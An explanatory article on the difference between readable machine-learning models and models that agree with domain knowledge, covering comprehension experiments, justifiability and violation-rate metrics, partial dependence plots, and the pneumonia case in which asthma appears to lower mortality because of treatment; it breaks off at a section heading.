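# Syntactic and epistemic interpretability: readable models and their agreement with domain knowledge

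## What is the difference between a readable model and one that agrees with domain knowledge?

A machine-learning program uses records of past cases to build a model, which is a procedure that turns the known facts about a new case into a prediction. Interpretability usually means how well a person can understand that procedure, but the word covers more than one property. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, illustrate this with a weather model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. The model is easy to apply with a calendar, but implausible to anyone who has experienced a few weeks of weather.

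The authors, three computer scientists who study learned rules, rate this model high on syntactic interpretability, which is how well a user can understand a model and apply it to new cases. They rate it low on epistemic interpretability, which is how far the model's content agrees with domain knowledge, or what experts in the subject already hold to be true. The weather model is an exaggerated example, but real models can also be easy to read and disagree with domain knowledge. A program that learned from hospital records produced a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, which is about as easy to read as the rule about odd days.

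### Rules, trees and curves

The distinction developed around models that people can in principle read. The smallest of their common forms is a single rule, such as this one from *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018): if the veil is white and the odour is foul, then the mushroom is poisonous. The conditions come before "then" and the prediction comes after it. A learned rule usually comes with two numbers, confidence and support. Suppose the data hold 1,800 mushrooms, 100 of them have a white veil and a foul odour, and 90 of those 100 are poisonous. The rule's confidence is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and its support is 90 out of 1,800, or 5%. Both numbers are calculated from the data alone, so they don't measure whether the rule agrees with what mycologists know.

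Someone who understands every rule in a model still cannot apply it without knowing the convention for using the rules together. Fürnkranz's lecture slides, *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning*, give three rules that a conventional learner found in a widely used mushroom dataset. The rules classify a mushroom as poisonous if it has a foul odour (2,160 poisonous mushrooms fit, and no edible ones), buff gills (1,152 and none) or a pungent odour (256 and none). Adding a last line, "otherwise edible", makes this a rule list, in which the user starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits. In an unordered rule set, rules can conflict, and the answer can depend on the convention. If two rules with weights of 0.7 and 0.8 point to one class and a rule with a weight of 0.9 points to another, picking the heaviest single rule gives the second class, while adding up the weights gives the first.

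A decision tree applies a sequence of tests. For the same mushrooms, it might first check the odour, classify a mushroom as poisonous if the odour is foul or pungent, and otherwise check the colour of the gills. As Kliegr and colleagues point out, each path from the first test to a final classification amounts to a rule, so a tree is a set of rules in another layout.

A generalized additive model, or GAM, looks different. It has one separately plotted curve for each input, and the prediction is the sum of the values that the user reads off the curves. Take an invented GAM for the price of flats. It starts from a base of 200,000 euros; the curve for floor area adds 50,000 at 80 square metres; the curve for distance from a station subtracts 20,000 at two kilometres; the predicted price is 230,000. Each curve is a shape function, since it shows how one input changes the prediction. (Where the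 outcome is yes or no, a further step converts the sum into a probability.)

None of these forms guarantees that a person can read the result. In *Explainable and interpretable machine learning and data mining*, Atzmueller, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2024) mention a decision tree with hundreds of splits and a very concise model whose input names mean nothing to the reader.

To compare a model with domain knowledge, someone has to state that knowledge as a condition the model can satisfy or violate. The most common form is a monotonicity constraint, which requires that the prediction never fall (or never rise) as one input rises and the others stay fixed. For the flats, one such constraint is that if two flats differ only in floor area, the larger must never get the lower predicted price. In symbols, if *f* is the model and the inputs *x* and *x′* differ only in floor area, with *x′* the larger,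 then *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x′*). In a GAM, the user only has to check whether the curve for floor area ever turns downward. A tree may split on floor area in several places, and the user then has to compare the predictions at the ends of many paths. Two readable models can therefore differ in how easily an expert can spot a conflict with domain knowledge.

### Three aspects and three definitions

Fürnkranz and colleagues add a third aspect to syntactic and epistemic interpretability, which they call pragmatic interpretability: how well the model serves the user's purpose. Fürnkranz's slides summarize the three aspects as questions. Can we read and understand the model? Does it connect to previous knowledge? Does it appear to be useful?

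The last two are easy to confuse, but another weather model helps to separate them. It predicts that tomorrow's temperature will be roughly the same as today's. Everyone can apply this model, and it fits everyone's experience, since one day usually resembles the next. It does very well by the standards of the odd-and-even model. But it offers nothing to a person who wants an explanation of the forecast, so its pragmatic interpretability is low. The problem is a mismatch between the model and the request, and the same model may be enough for someone deciding whether to take a coat.

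Fürnkranz and colleagues connect this with an old division in the philosophy of explanation. In Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's classical account, an explanation succeeds if its conclusion follows logically from its premises. Bas van Fraassen proposed instead that an explanation answers a why-question, so a good answer depends on who is asking and what they want to know. A doctor asking why a patient caught a disease may want to know about her medical condition, while the patient may want to know about her habits. Both answers can be true and consistent with medical knowledge. Pragmatic interpretability therefore depends on the user, whereas agreement with medical knowledge does not.

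The paper then gives three definitions meant to be more exact than the three aspects. Each ranks two models, and none sets a threshold for calling a model interpretable.

**Comprehensibility** is the measurable form of syntactic interpretability. One model is more comprehensible than another, for a given task, if users make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases drawn at random from that task. The definition comes from *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, a study by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues of how well people could use programs that a computer had learned. A mistake here means a departure from the model's output, whether or not that output is true. Someone who uses the odd-and-even model to forecast a warm spell for the 3rd of the month has made no mistake, even if it snows. As a reviewer pointed out, this definition matches the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's view that understanding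 a text means being able to draw valid conclusions from it.

**Justifiability** is the measurable form of epistemic interpretability. One model is more justifiable than another if it violates fewer constraints from prior knowledge. These constraints may be hard, meaning a model must meet them, or soft, meaning it should preferably meet them. Some concern a single input, such as monotonicity, and others concern several, such as a preference for one group of inputs over another. The odd-and-even model violates the simple constraint that temperature should not depend on whether the date is odd or even.

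How justifiable a model is under this definition depends heavily on which constraints have been written down. Fürnkranz and colleagues remark that a default model, which puts every case in the same class, is trivial to understand but hardly justifiable. That seems right, but such a model satisfies every monotonicity constraint because its prediction never changes. It violates the constraints only if they also include something like "the odour of a mushroom affects whether it is poisonous". The paper is also unclear about whose knowledge counts. It describes the epistemic aspect in terms of existing domain knowledge, but its definition of justifiability refers to the user's prior knowledge, and a user may know very little. From here on, domain knowledge means the knowledge of experts.

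**Plausibility** is how likely a user is to accept a model or an explanation. Fürnkranz and colleagues measure it in their crowdsourcing experiments, and it can vary between models that do equally well on the other two definitions. The slides by Fürnkranz list learned rules about the quality of life in cities, along with users' ratings. Users gave a high rating to the rule that quality of life is high where many events take place. They gave a low rating to the rule that it is high where at least one record was made and at least 22 companies or organisations have their headquarters. Both rules separate the good cities from the bad ones well. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, both are also compatible with what people know about cities, since a place with recording studios and many firms is probably prosperous. Counting violated constraints would therefore not distinguish the two rules,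 even though users preferred the first.

The paper is inconsistent about where plausibility belongs. Its discussion of justifiability calls plausibility an aspect of epistemic interpretability, along with trustworthiness and credibility. A few paragraphs later it introduces plausibility as a pragmatic aspect, and Fürnkranz's slides equate plausibility with pragmatic interpretability. The 2024 article by Atzmueller and colleagues, which shares two authors with the earlier paper, classifies the measures differently. It gives user acceptance its own heading, separate from semantic properties and utility. It also places the test in which people apply what they have learned to new problems under utility, whereas the earlier paper treated it as syntactic.

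A user can accept a rule that every expert would reject, or reject one that every expert would endorse. A user can also accept a rule without having understood it. Kliegr and colleagues, who use plausibility as their measure of interpretability, concede that this happens in many cases. From here on, plausibility therefore means only acceptance by users, epistemic interpretability or justifiability means agreement with experts, and pragmatic interpretability means usefulness for a purpose.

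### Where the terms come from

The idea that a learned model should be understandable as well as accurate is older than any of these definitions. In the 1980s the British computer scientist Donald Michie defined machine learning by two criteria, the accuracy of a program's predictions and the comprehensibility of its hypotheses. According to Muggleton and colleagues, the definitions of the 1990s tended to keep only accuracy because comprehensibility, unlike accuracy, was not easy to measure, and this ultimately favoured statistical methods over those that produce symbolic rules.

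Yves Kodratoff, a French researcher, protested against this from the side of industry in a Vienna lecture, *The Comprehensibility Manifesto* (Kodratoff, 1994). While preparing a talk on industrial uses of machine learning, he had looked for what they had in common. Some applications needed very simple algorithms and others the most elaborate ones; some had very noisy data and others could tolerate no noise. All they had in common was that users demanded results they could comprehend, and grew more enthusiastic the more comprehensible the results were. "The problem is that we do not understand comprehensibility!" he wrote in his abstract, and he proposed to make it an acknowledged research topic. His complaint was about whether users can read and understand results, and the abstract does not distinguish results they cannot follow from results they follow but reject.

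That separation came with the term justifiability, which Fürnkranz and colleagues credit to a 2010 paper by David Martens and Bart Baesens. The idea seems to be a little older, since later surveys cite 2006 work from the same group for it. In *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective*, Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues then set out accuracy, comprehensibility and justifiability as three things a user should want from a model that sorts cases into classes. They provided a taxonomy of the constraints that a domain can impose and a metric for justifiability, which they applied to credit scoring. Credit scoring suits the idea because a bank knows a good deal about borrowers before it looks at any data, and a model that contradicts this knowledge will meet resistance however well it predicts.

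In *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations*, Bibal and Frénay (2016) sorted the literature's many near-synonyms for interpretability into two levels. The first contains words that mean the same thing: understandability, comprehensibility and, with some qualification, "mental fit", an older term for how well a person can grasp and evaluate a model. The second contains terms for other problems, including usability, acceptability, interestingness and justifiability, which can be measured only if interpretability can also be measured. They give the example of a decision tree with only three nodes, which is probably interpretable but which medical experts may reject as too simple for the subject.

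Fürnkranz and colleagues adopted this grouping but made justifiability part of interpretability, whereas Bibal and Frénay treat it as a related but separate property. The odd-and-even model contradicts what we know about weather, which makes it less interpretable in Fürnkranz and colleagues' view, while in Bibal and Frénay's view it is wrong but still as interpretable as a model can be.

This disagreement is largely about a word. Both papers want readability and agreement with domain knowledge assessed separately, so a careful author could record the same facts in either vocabulary. The difference matters when somebody uses "interpretable" without qualification. Bibal and Frénay note that some countries legally require lenders to give clear reasons for refusing credit, and they infer that a lender's model must be interpretable. If that only means readable, a bank could comply with a rule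 that refuses every application made on an odd-numbered day, but it could not if the word also covers agreement with domain knowledge. The same ambiguity affects research papers. Atzmueller and colleagues observe that syntactic assessments of interpretability are more common than semantic ones, which consider how a model's content relates to background knowledge, and that user studies are rarer still. They attribute this to the effort involved. Counting the conditions in a rule takes almost no time, but comparing a model with background knowledge requires somebody to supply that knowledge. A paper that reports an interpretable model has therefore most likely shown only that the model is small or belongs to a family with a reputation for being readable. That is the right sort of evidence for readability, but it doesn't show that the model agrees with domain knowledge, which the broader meaning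 also requires.

One problem with the broad meaning is that a model can become more interpretable without changing. Suppose a readable model contains a true fact that no expert yet knows and that contradicts what experts believe. On the broad meaning, the model will become more interpretable once experts accept the fact, even though it was always easy to read. Bibal and Frénay also list reasons for wanting interpretable models that fit the narrow meaning best. Medical experts need to understand the reasoning behind a diagnosis, particularly when it surprises them, and they can detect an anomaly in a model only if they can read it. In both cases, the expert can read the model but disagrees with it, and the disagreement makes reading it worthwhile. A single score for both properties would hide this, because a low score could mean either that the expert could not follow the model or that she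 followed it and thought it was wrong. The narrow meaning therefore seems clearer, though the broad one is a useful reminder that making a model readable may not be enough. Adding "syntactic" or "epistemic" avoids the ambiguity under either usage.

### How the aspects depend on one another

Fürnkranz and colleagues do not regard the three aspects as independent. They make two claims about the order in which they come. Syntactic interpretability is a prerequisite of the other two, because a person has to understand a model before she can check it against what is known. For this they cite Bibal and Frénay, who do hold that justifiability depends on interpretability, and that a model has to be interpretable to be acceptable but not the other way round. (One of Fürnkranz's slides reports the dependence in reverse, with interpretability resting on justifiability and acceptance; the 2016 paper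 does not claim that.)

The other claim, that epistemic interpretability is a prerequisite of pragmatic interpretability, is their own. They argue that a model that conflicts with the user's prior knowledge will also have little pragmatic value to that user. They apply the same reasoning to acceptance and write that a theory which does not conform to domain knowledge is not plausible. Bibal and Frénay make no such link. In their scheme, usability and acceptability depend on whether people can read the model, and they do not mention whether it agrees with the experts. The paper supports each of its two claims with a sentence or so of reasoning and no experiment. The claim about pragmatic value is much more demanding than the other, since it implies that a user can get little out of a model that contradicts what she already believes.

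## How is each kind of interpretability measured?

To test whether readability has to come before agreement with domain knowledge, researchers must measure the two separately. They measure readability by giving people a model and recording how well and how fast they use it. They measure agreement by writing some domain knowledge as constraints and counting how often the model breaks them. Experts have to supply the constraints, but people may not need to read the model.

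### Comprehension tests

Muggleton and colleagues based their measure on school reading comprehension tests, in which pupils read a passage and answer questions about it. Their participants instead briefly studied a short program made of logical rules and answered questions about that. The program's comprehensibility is the average share of correct answers across participants, a definition the group first set out in a 2017 paper led by Ute Schmid. The researchers also recorded how long participants took, and how often participants could give the ordinary name of a concept that the program defined under a meaningless label.

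For their first experiment they used family relations. The 78 participants, cognitive science students in Osnabrück who had all taken a course in logic programming, read programs that defined a relation called only *p*. In one of them, *p* held between two people if the first was a parent of somebody who was a parent of the second. The students answered seven questions about who stood in this relation to whom, and they also suggested a name for *p*. The 50 students who recognized it as "grandparent" averaged 6.56 correct answers out of seven, against 5.04 for the 23 who gave a wrong name. The gap was wider for "ancestor", at 5.75 against 3.08. (On the strict definition people should answer without looking back at the program, but the students saw it again beside the first question.)

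Fürnkranz and colleagues remark that naming brings in an epistemic element. A student who recognizes "grandparent" has connected the program with something she already knew, and she can then answer from her knowledge of families without tracing the rules. Muggleton and colleagues concede that the influence may run the other way, with skill at working through rules helping students recognize the concept. They also found that telling students to think of a name before answering did not raise their scores, which seems to favour this second explanation.

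In the second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in an invented chemistry, so prior knowledge was no help. They asked 22 new students to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven before reading the rules that a learning program had found in the same examples, and 5.24 afterward. Some of that gain could be from practice, but most of it probably came from reading the rules, because another 21 students who read them without first trying to work out the rule averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. People can apparently apply a rule correctly even when they could not have found it themselves.

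### Errors and response times

Error rates are less informative when the model is small and the user can consult it. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked researchers, university staff and students 98 questions about decision trees. Of these respondents, 69 did the first task and 52 did the whole survey. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammal, bird and fish, and had between 3 and 11 leaves, the end points where a tree gives its classification. When respondents only had to classify an animal, 97.6% of their answers were correct, and the few mistakes looked like random slips. These trees therefore hardly differ by the definition of comprehensibility, which counts such mistakes.

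Respondents made more mistakes on other tasks. They were right 96.0% of the time when they checked whether a tree agreed with a statement about animals, and 87.7% when they worked out which of an animal's attributes would have to change for the tree to put it in a different class. When they had to find the property that made some members of a class unusual, such as birds that do not fly, they were right 72.8% of the time. On this last task, respondents with a doctorate in data mining got 89% right and students 64%. The error rate for a tree therefore depends on the task and on who does it.

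Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, also had trouble using mistakes as a measure and learned more from response times. They studied decision sets, or unordered rule sets, and wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary one feature at a time. The rules described which foods or medicines suited a series of aliens. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules. They were asked to predict the system's recommendation, check whether a given recommendation was correct, or say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would alter that answer.

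Neither longer rule sets nor additional concepts had a significant effect on accuracy. This may be partly because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 people recruited. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy figures. Each extra line added about one second to response times, though this effect remained significant after correction for multiple tests in only one of the two settings. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds. Repeating the same condition in several rules made no significant difference.

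When several rules share a combination of conditions, the writer can repeat it in full each time or define it once and give it a name. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer with the named version. Muggleton and colleagues had tested a similar difference in their family programs, where a helper concept for "parent" cuts the definition of a great-grandparent from eight rules to three. The concept helped only in the hardest condition for that definition, and the effect fell short of conventional significance (*p* = 0.09).

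The study by Lage and colleagues is a nearly pure test of syntactic interpretability because respondents know nothing about its aliens. Piltaver and colleagues instead chose animals, which everyone knows about, to avoid differences in familiarity between respondents. But a respondent who knows that dolphins are mammals can check her path through the tree against that knowledge, so some of the 97.6% may reflect respondents' knowledge of biology as well as their reading of the tree.

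Studies that compare whole formats are harder to generalize from. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared three formats on a credit-scoring problem. Their decision tables listed combinations of conditions so that every applicant fit exactly one. Business students who had never used any of the formats classified applicants, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded accuracy, time and confidence. Tables did significantly better on all three measures, and most students found them easiest to use. But Lage and colleagues cite an older study of games in which users preferred trees to tables.

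The fastest explanation format can change even within one study. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, an experiment on medical diagnosis with a conversational AI, participants finished fastest with a table when the AI was unreliable (91 seconds on average, against 107 with a decision tree). When the AI was reliable, they finished fastest with the tree (79 seconds on average, against 85 with the table). These times cover the whole diagnostic task, so they reflect how people worked with the AI as well as how easily they read its explanations.

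### Model size as a proxy

Most papers skip such tests and report the number of leaves, rules or conditions instead. Michael Pazzani complained in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only thing that matters. In a later position paper on comprehensible classification, Alex Freitas listed several drawbacks of using size as the only measure.

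The experiments since then suggest that size matters somewhat, but other things matter more. In the alien study, one new concept added as much time as about six extra lines. Among the family programs, students scored lowest on "ancestor", which has a short definition that refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor). They scored higher on the much longer great-grandparent program.

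Piltaver and colleagues found that the most important factor for trees was question depth, which is how far down the tree the user must go to answer. When they increased question depth in the classification task but kept the tree's size and branching the same, answers took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons. Adding leaves also slowed people down, but only when the questions weren't trivial. This makes sense because someone classifying one animal follows one path and can ignore the rest of the tree.

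Two decision trees with the same number of leaves can take different amounts of work to use. In one tree with eight leaves, every case passes through three tests. In another, 90% of cases reach a leaf after one test, and the rest continue down a long chain with leaves at depths 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7. If those seven leaves share the other 10% of cases equally, the second tree needs only about 1.4 tests on average, though the deepest cases need seven. Piltaver and colleagues propose replacing the leaf count with a weighted sum of the leaves' depths, which can reflect this difference.

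Size is probably a better proxy when an expert wants to check whether anything in a tree contradicts her knowledge, because she has to read every path, including those that hardly any cases follow.

### Counting violations

Besides credit scoring, Martens and colleagues tried their justifiability metric on customer churn, the problem of predicting which customers will leave a company. As Fürnkranz and colleagues summarize it, the metric looks at how often the model needs each input to tell one class from another. If *p*₁ is the share of cases in which it needs the first input, *p*₂ the share for the second and so on, the score is essentially a weighted sum:

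*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

A bank could use such a score to check whether a model relies on the inputs its credit officers consider relevant. The summary does not explain how the score accounts for the direction of an effect, which experts often care about. A model may rely heavily on income, as the officers would want, but still treat high earners as riskier.

A violation rate measures how often a model's predictions break a constraint on direction. The officers hold that risk should not rise with income. Suppose a model predicts that, among applicants who are otherwise alike, 8% of those with low incomes will default, 12% of those with middle incomes and 5% of those with high incomes. Of the three pairs of income groups, only the low and middle pair breaks the constraint, because predicted risk rises from 8% to 12%. The violation rate is therefore 1/3.

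If the constraint is hard, a single violation rules the model out, however low the rate. If it is soft, the bank can weigh the rate against other criteria, and may accept a model with a rate of 1/3 if it predicts defaults much better than a model with a rate of zero. The same constraint can be hard for one user and soft for another. A lender that must defend each refusal to the applicant has more reason to make the income constraint hard than an analyst who only wants to forecast total losses.

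The simple rate gives the three pairs of income groups equal weight, however many people are in each group. Another option is to count pairs of applicants. For example, two banks with 1,000 applicants each might use this model. The first has 600 applicants with low incomes, 300 with middle incomes and 100 with high incomes, while the second has 100, 300 and 600.

| Income groups compared | Predicted risk | Breaks the constraint? | Pairs of applicants, first bank | Pairs of applicants, second bank |
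|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and middle | 8%, then 12% | Yes | 180,000 | 30,000 |
| Low and high | 8%, then 5% | No | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Middle and high | 12%, then 5% | No | 30,000 | 180,000 |
| Violation rate | | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/9 |

The same model's violation rate is six times as high at the first bank as at the second. I don't think either weighting is the correct one in general.

The weighted rate measures how often the violation would affect a comparison between two of a bank's applicants, while the unweighted rate describes the model regardless of who applies. Neither rate depends on the size of the violation, so a rise from 8% to 8.1% would count as much as the rise to 12%.

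Similar choices come up when there are several constraints. On a plain count of violations, a model that gets the effect of income wrong would score the same as one that predicts lower risk for people who have defaulted before, though most credit officers would surely find the second error worse. Weighting the constraints can fix this, but the score then partly reflects the judgement of whoever chose the weights.

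A count also cannot represent disagreement among experts. If one officer believes that risk falls steadily with age and another that it rises again after retirement, a curve that turns upward at 65 violates the first officer's constraint and satisfies the second's. The bank could report a score for each officer, or it could keep only the constraints they agree on, but that would leave out the questions on which they most need evidence.

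### Probing a model that nobody can read

Nothing in the income example required the officers to see inside the model. They needed three predictions, which a neural network with millions of internal numbers can supply as easily as a rule list. A common tool for this kind of probing is the partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To draw one for income, an analyst takes every applicant in the records, changes the income to 20,000 euros, leaves everything else as it was, runs the model on the altered records and averages the predictions. She then repeats this for 30,000 euros, 40,000 euros and so on, and plots the averages. In symbols, if *f* is the model, *v* the chosen income and *z*ᵢ everything else in the record of applicant *i*, the height of the curve is

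PD(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*v*, *z*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all *n* applicants. For a GAM that adds its curves directly into the prediction, this reproduces the shape function for income, apart from a shift up or down. For a black box it gives the expert a curve to inspect where the model itself has none.

The averaging can hide violations. Suppose half the applicants are self-employed, and raising their income from 20,000 to 40,000 euros lowers their predicted risk from 10% to 6%. For the other half, who are employees, the same change raises predicted risk from 4% to 6%. The average falls from 7% to 6%, so the plot satisfies the constraint although the model violates it for half the applicants. Drawing a separate curve for each applicant exposes these violations. Altered records may also describe people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the model's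 predictions for them may mean very little.

Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*, compared neural networks with a written medical protocol for predicting diabetes within five years, using the records of 768 women. The protocol's two rules predict diabetes for patients with a body mass index of at least 30 and a glucose level of at least 126, and no diabetes for those with an index of at most 25 and a glucose level of at most 100. It gives no answer for anyone else. Their measure, relative accuracy, is the share of the protocol's correct predictions that the model also gets right. If the protocol is right about 200 patients and the model is right about 190 of these, the model's relative accuracy is 0.95.

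One network learned from the data alone, and another gave extra weight in training to the cases that the protocol gets right. Their ordinary accuracy was almost the same (0.762 and 0.765), but their relative accuracy was 0.903 and 0.965. The second network's higher score is not very surprising, because its training emphasized exactly the cases that relative accuracy counts. The more useful finding is that the difference did not show up in ordinary accuracy. Relative accuracy does not penalize a model for departing from the protocol where the protocol is wrong. This seems sensible, but it means the metric measures how many of the protocol's correct answers the model preserves more than its overall agreement with the protocol.

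A model can also give the same answer as the protocol for a different reason. To detect this, Sirocchi and colleagues fitted small sets of readable rules to each network's predictions and compared the rules with the protocol. They divided each input into intervals at the thresholds in the rules, then counted the intervals that both the fitted rule and the protocol's rule allow or both exclude. With the protocol's thresholds, body mass index and glucose have three intervals each, and the protocol's diabetes rule allows only the top interval of both. The rule "diabetes if glucose is at least 126" allows the top interval for glucose and all three for body mass index, so it matches the protocol on four of the six intervals. Both rules give the same answer for a patient with a body mass index of 35 and a glucose level of 150, so relative accuracy does not distinguish them on that patient. By the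 interval measure, the network trained with extra weight on the protocol's correct cases was consistently closer to the protocol. But the fitted rules only approximate the network, so the result depends on their faithfulness, meaning how accurately they describe what the network computes.

These methods are evidence against the claim by Fürnkranz and colleagues that one must comprehend a model before checking it against existing knowledge. Their own definition of justifiability requires only a count of violated constraints, and for many constraints a computer can count violations from predictions alone. The claim is more plausible when the question is whether the model reasons as the experts do, since Sirocchi and colleagues had to produce readable rules before they could compare the model's reasons with the experts'.

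Probing is also limited, whatever plot is used, to constraints that somebody has written down, and these may be wrong. The glucose rule above may be an example of a wrong one. Its threshold of 126 is the usual one for diagnosis after a fast, but these records give glucose two hours after a sugary drink, for which doctors ordinarily use 200. A lower threshold might still be defensible because the rule concerns future risk, but a network could depart from the rule and agree with a diabetologist.

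The larger difficulty is that experts may not state everything they know. A doctor listing constraints for a pneumonia model might begin with age and blood pressure and never reach asthma. A model with 50 inputs has 50 single effects and 1,225 possible pairwise interactions, and few experts would have the patience to state an expectation about each. If the doctor can read the model, she doesn't need the list, because she will see that the effect of asthma is in the wrong direction when she reaches that line.

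## Why do accurate, readable models contradict experts?

The asthma rule comes from a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Outpatient care would save money, and it would be safer for low-risk patients because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project.

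The project's most accurate model was a neural network. On one dataset its AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a single weight. (The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Another program in the project learned rules that were less accurate than the network but that people could read. According to one rule, a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

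Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) that the team took this rule to the project's doctors. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. They reasoned that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and that hospitals admit them at once, sometimes directly to intensive care. This care apparently worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The 2015 paper states this explanation as fact, while the 2017 account presents it as the doctors' judgement. Neither reports how many asthmatic patients in the data went to intensive care.

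The team decided not to use the neural network on patients. They assumed that it too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix that in several ways, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. They worried about other patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, the network may have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

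Two decades later, Caruana and new colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 inputs for each of 14,199 patients, 1,542 (10.86%) of whom had died. They fitted a GAM and added ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. On 4,352 patients held out of the training data, this model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The gaps are small, but the readable model was at least as accurate as the others.

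It also contained the asthma effect and two similar effects that the original project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowered the predicted risk. The team's worry in the 1990s about unnoticed patterns therefore seems to have been justified.

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) analysed pneumonia records from 1989 that appear to be the same data. They found that the odds of dying were 20% lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain. For a patient at the average risk of 10.9%, 20% lower odds means a risk of about 8.9%. The researchers report that these effects do not depend on the type of model or the algorithm.

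### Treatment that looks like low risk

An invented example shows how good care can reverse the apparent effect of a disease. Suppose that asthmatic patients with pneumonia have a 20% risk of dying if they are at home and a 5% risk in intensive care, while other pneumonia patients have a 10% risk. A hospital sends all 1,000 of its asthmatic patients to intensive care, and 50 die. Of its 9,000 other patients, 900 die. A model trained on these records will correctly predict that asthmatic patients die half as often as the others. If the hospital then uses the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it will send home the asthmatic patients, and 200 of the next 1,000 will die instead of 50.

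The model estimates an asthmatic patient's risk of death under the care such patients have been getting, but the hospital needs to know the risk if the patient goes home. More records of the same kind would not help, because none would describe an asthmatic patient who went home. Caruana gives a similar example in an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal. If a hospital always gives aspirin to patients with certain heart conditions, its records cannot show what would happen to those patients without it.

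Real hospitals are less consistent than this. If a share *q* of asthmatic patients goes to intensive care, and the choice has nothing to do with how ill they are, their observed risk is

5% × *q* + 20% × (1 − *q*).

| Asthmatic patients in intensive care | Their observed risk | Apparent effect of asthma | Their risk at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | Halves the risk | 20% |
| 80% | 8% | Lowers it by a fifth | 20% |
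| Two-thirds | 10% | None | 20% |
| 50% | 12.5% | Raises it by a quarter | 20% |
| 0% | 20% | Doubles it | 20% |

The model contradicts the doctors only in the top two rows. When half of the asthmatic patients go to intensive care, the model correctly shows that asthma raises the risk, so it satisfies any constraint on the direction of the effect. But it puts these patients' risk at 12.5%, when their risk at home is 20%. The asthma rule was easy to catch because treatment had reversed the effect. An effect that treatment has only shrunk is also dangerous, and an expert who checks only its direction will miss it.

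The same model may be fine for an insurer, as Caruana pointed out in 2017. An insurer wants to know how many of its customers will die under the care they receive. In the invented hospital, 50 deaths per 1,000 asthmatic patients is the right number to plan for, as long as the hospital keeps treating them the same way. So a model can be useful even if it conflicts with the medical belief that asthma raises risk. This contradicts the claim by Fürnkranz and colleagues that epistemic interpretability is a prerequisite of pragmatic interpretability. They could reply that an insurer who knows how hospitals treat asthma would not see any conflict. That seems fair, but then a constraint such as "asthma must not lower risk" is incomplete without "for patients who get the same care".

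Treatment can also make mortality fall where doctors would expect it to keep rising. Lengerich and colleagues studied MIMIC, a set of intensive-care records collected by one hospital system over three decades. The healthy range for blood sodium is 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre, and mortality rises on both sides of it, as doctors would expect. But above 150 it starts to fall, and patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145. This pattern appeared in all three versions of the dataset. The newest version also records treatments, and patients in it received more water and electrolytes in the range where mortality falls.

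Creatinine, which builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, follows a similar pattern. In a widely used risk score, higher creatinine always means higher risk. In the newest MIMIC data, risk peaks at 3.5 milligrams per decilitre and then declines, and the decline coincides with greater use of continuous dialysis. This paradox has become stronger as treatment has improved. Other oddities have faded, including sudden rises in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60.

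This is better evidence for the treatment explanation than the pneumonia study offers, because the researchers could see the treatments in the records. They also simulated hospitals that treat patients above a threshold. Risk could drop suddenly at the threshold when the simulated doctors followed it strictly, and declined more gradually when they followed it loosely.

A dip in a curve is weaker evidence by itself. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found dips in mortality near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225 in an early version of MIMIC and attributed them to treatment thresholds. They then generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve and fitted GAMs to them. The GAMs built from small decision trees still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225, although the true curve had neither. Lengerich and colleagues also use this kind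 of GAM, so their sodium and creatinine results are convincing mainly because the treatment records match the curves.

### Problems with the records

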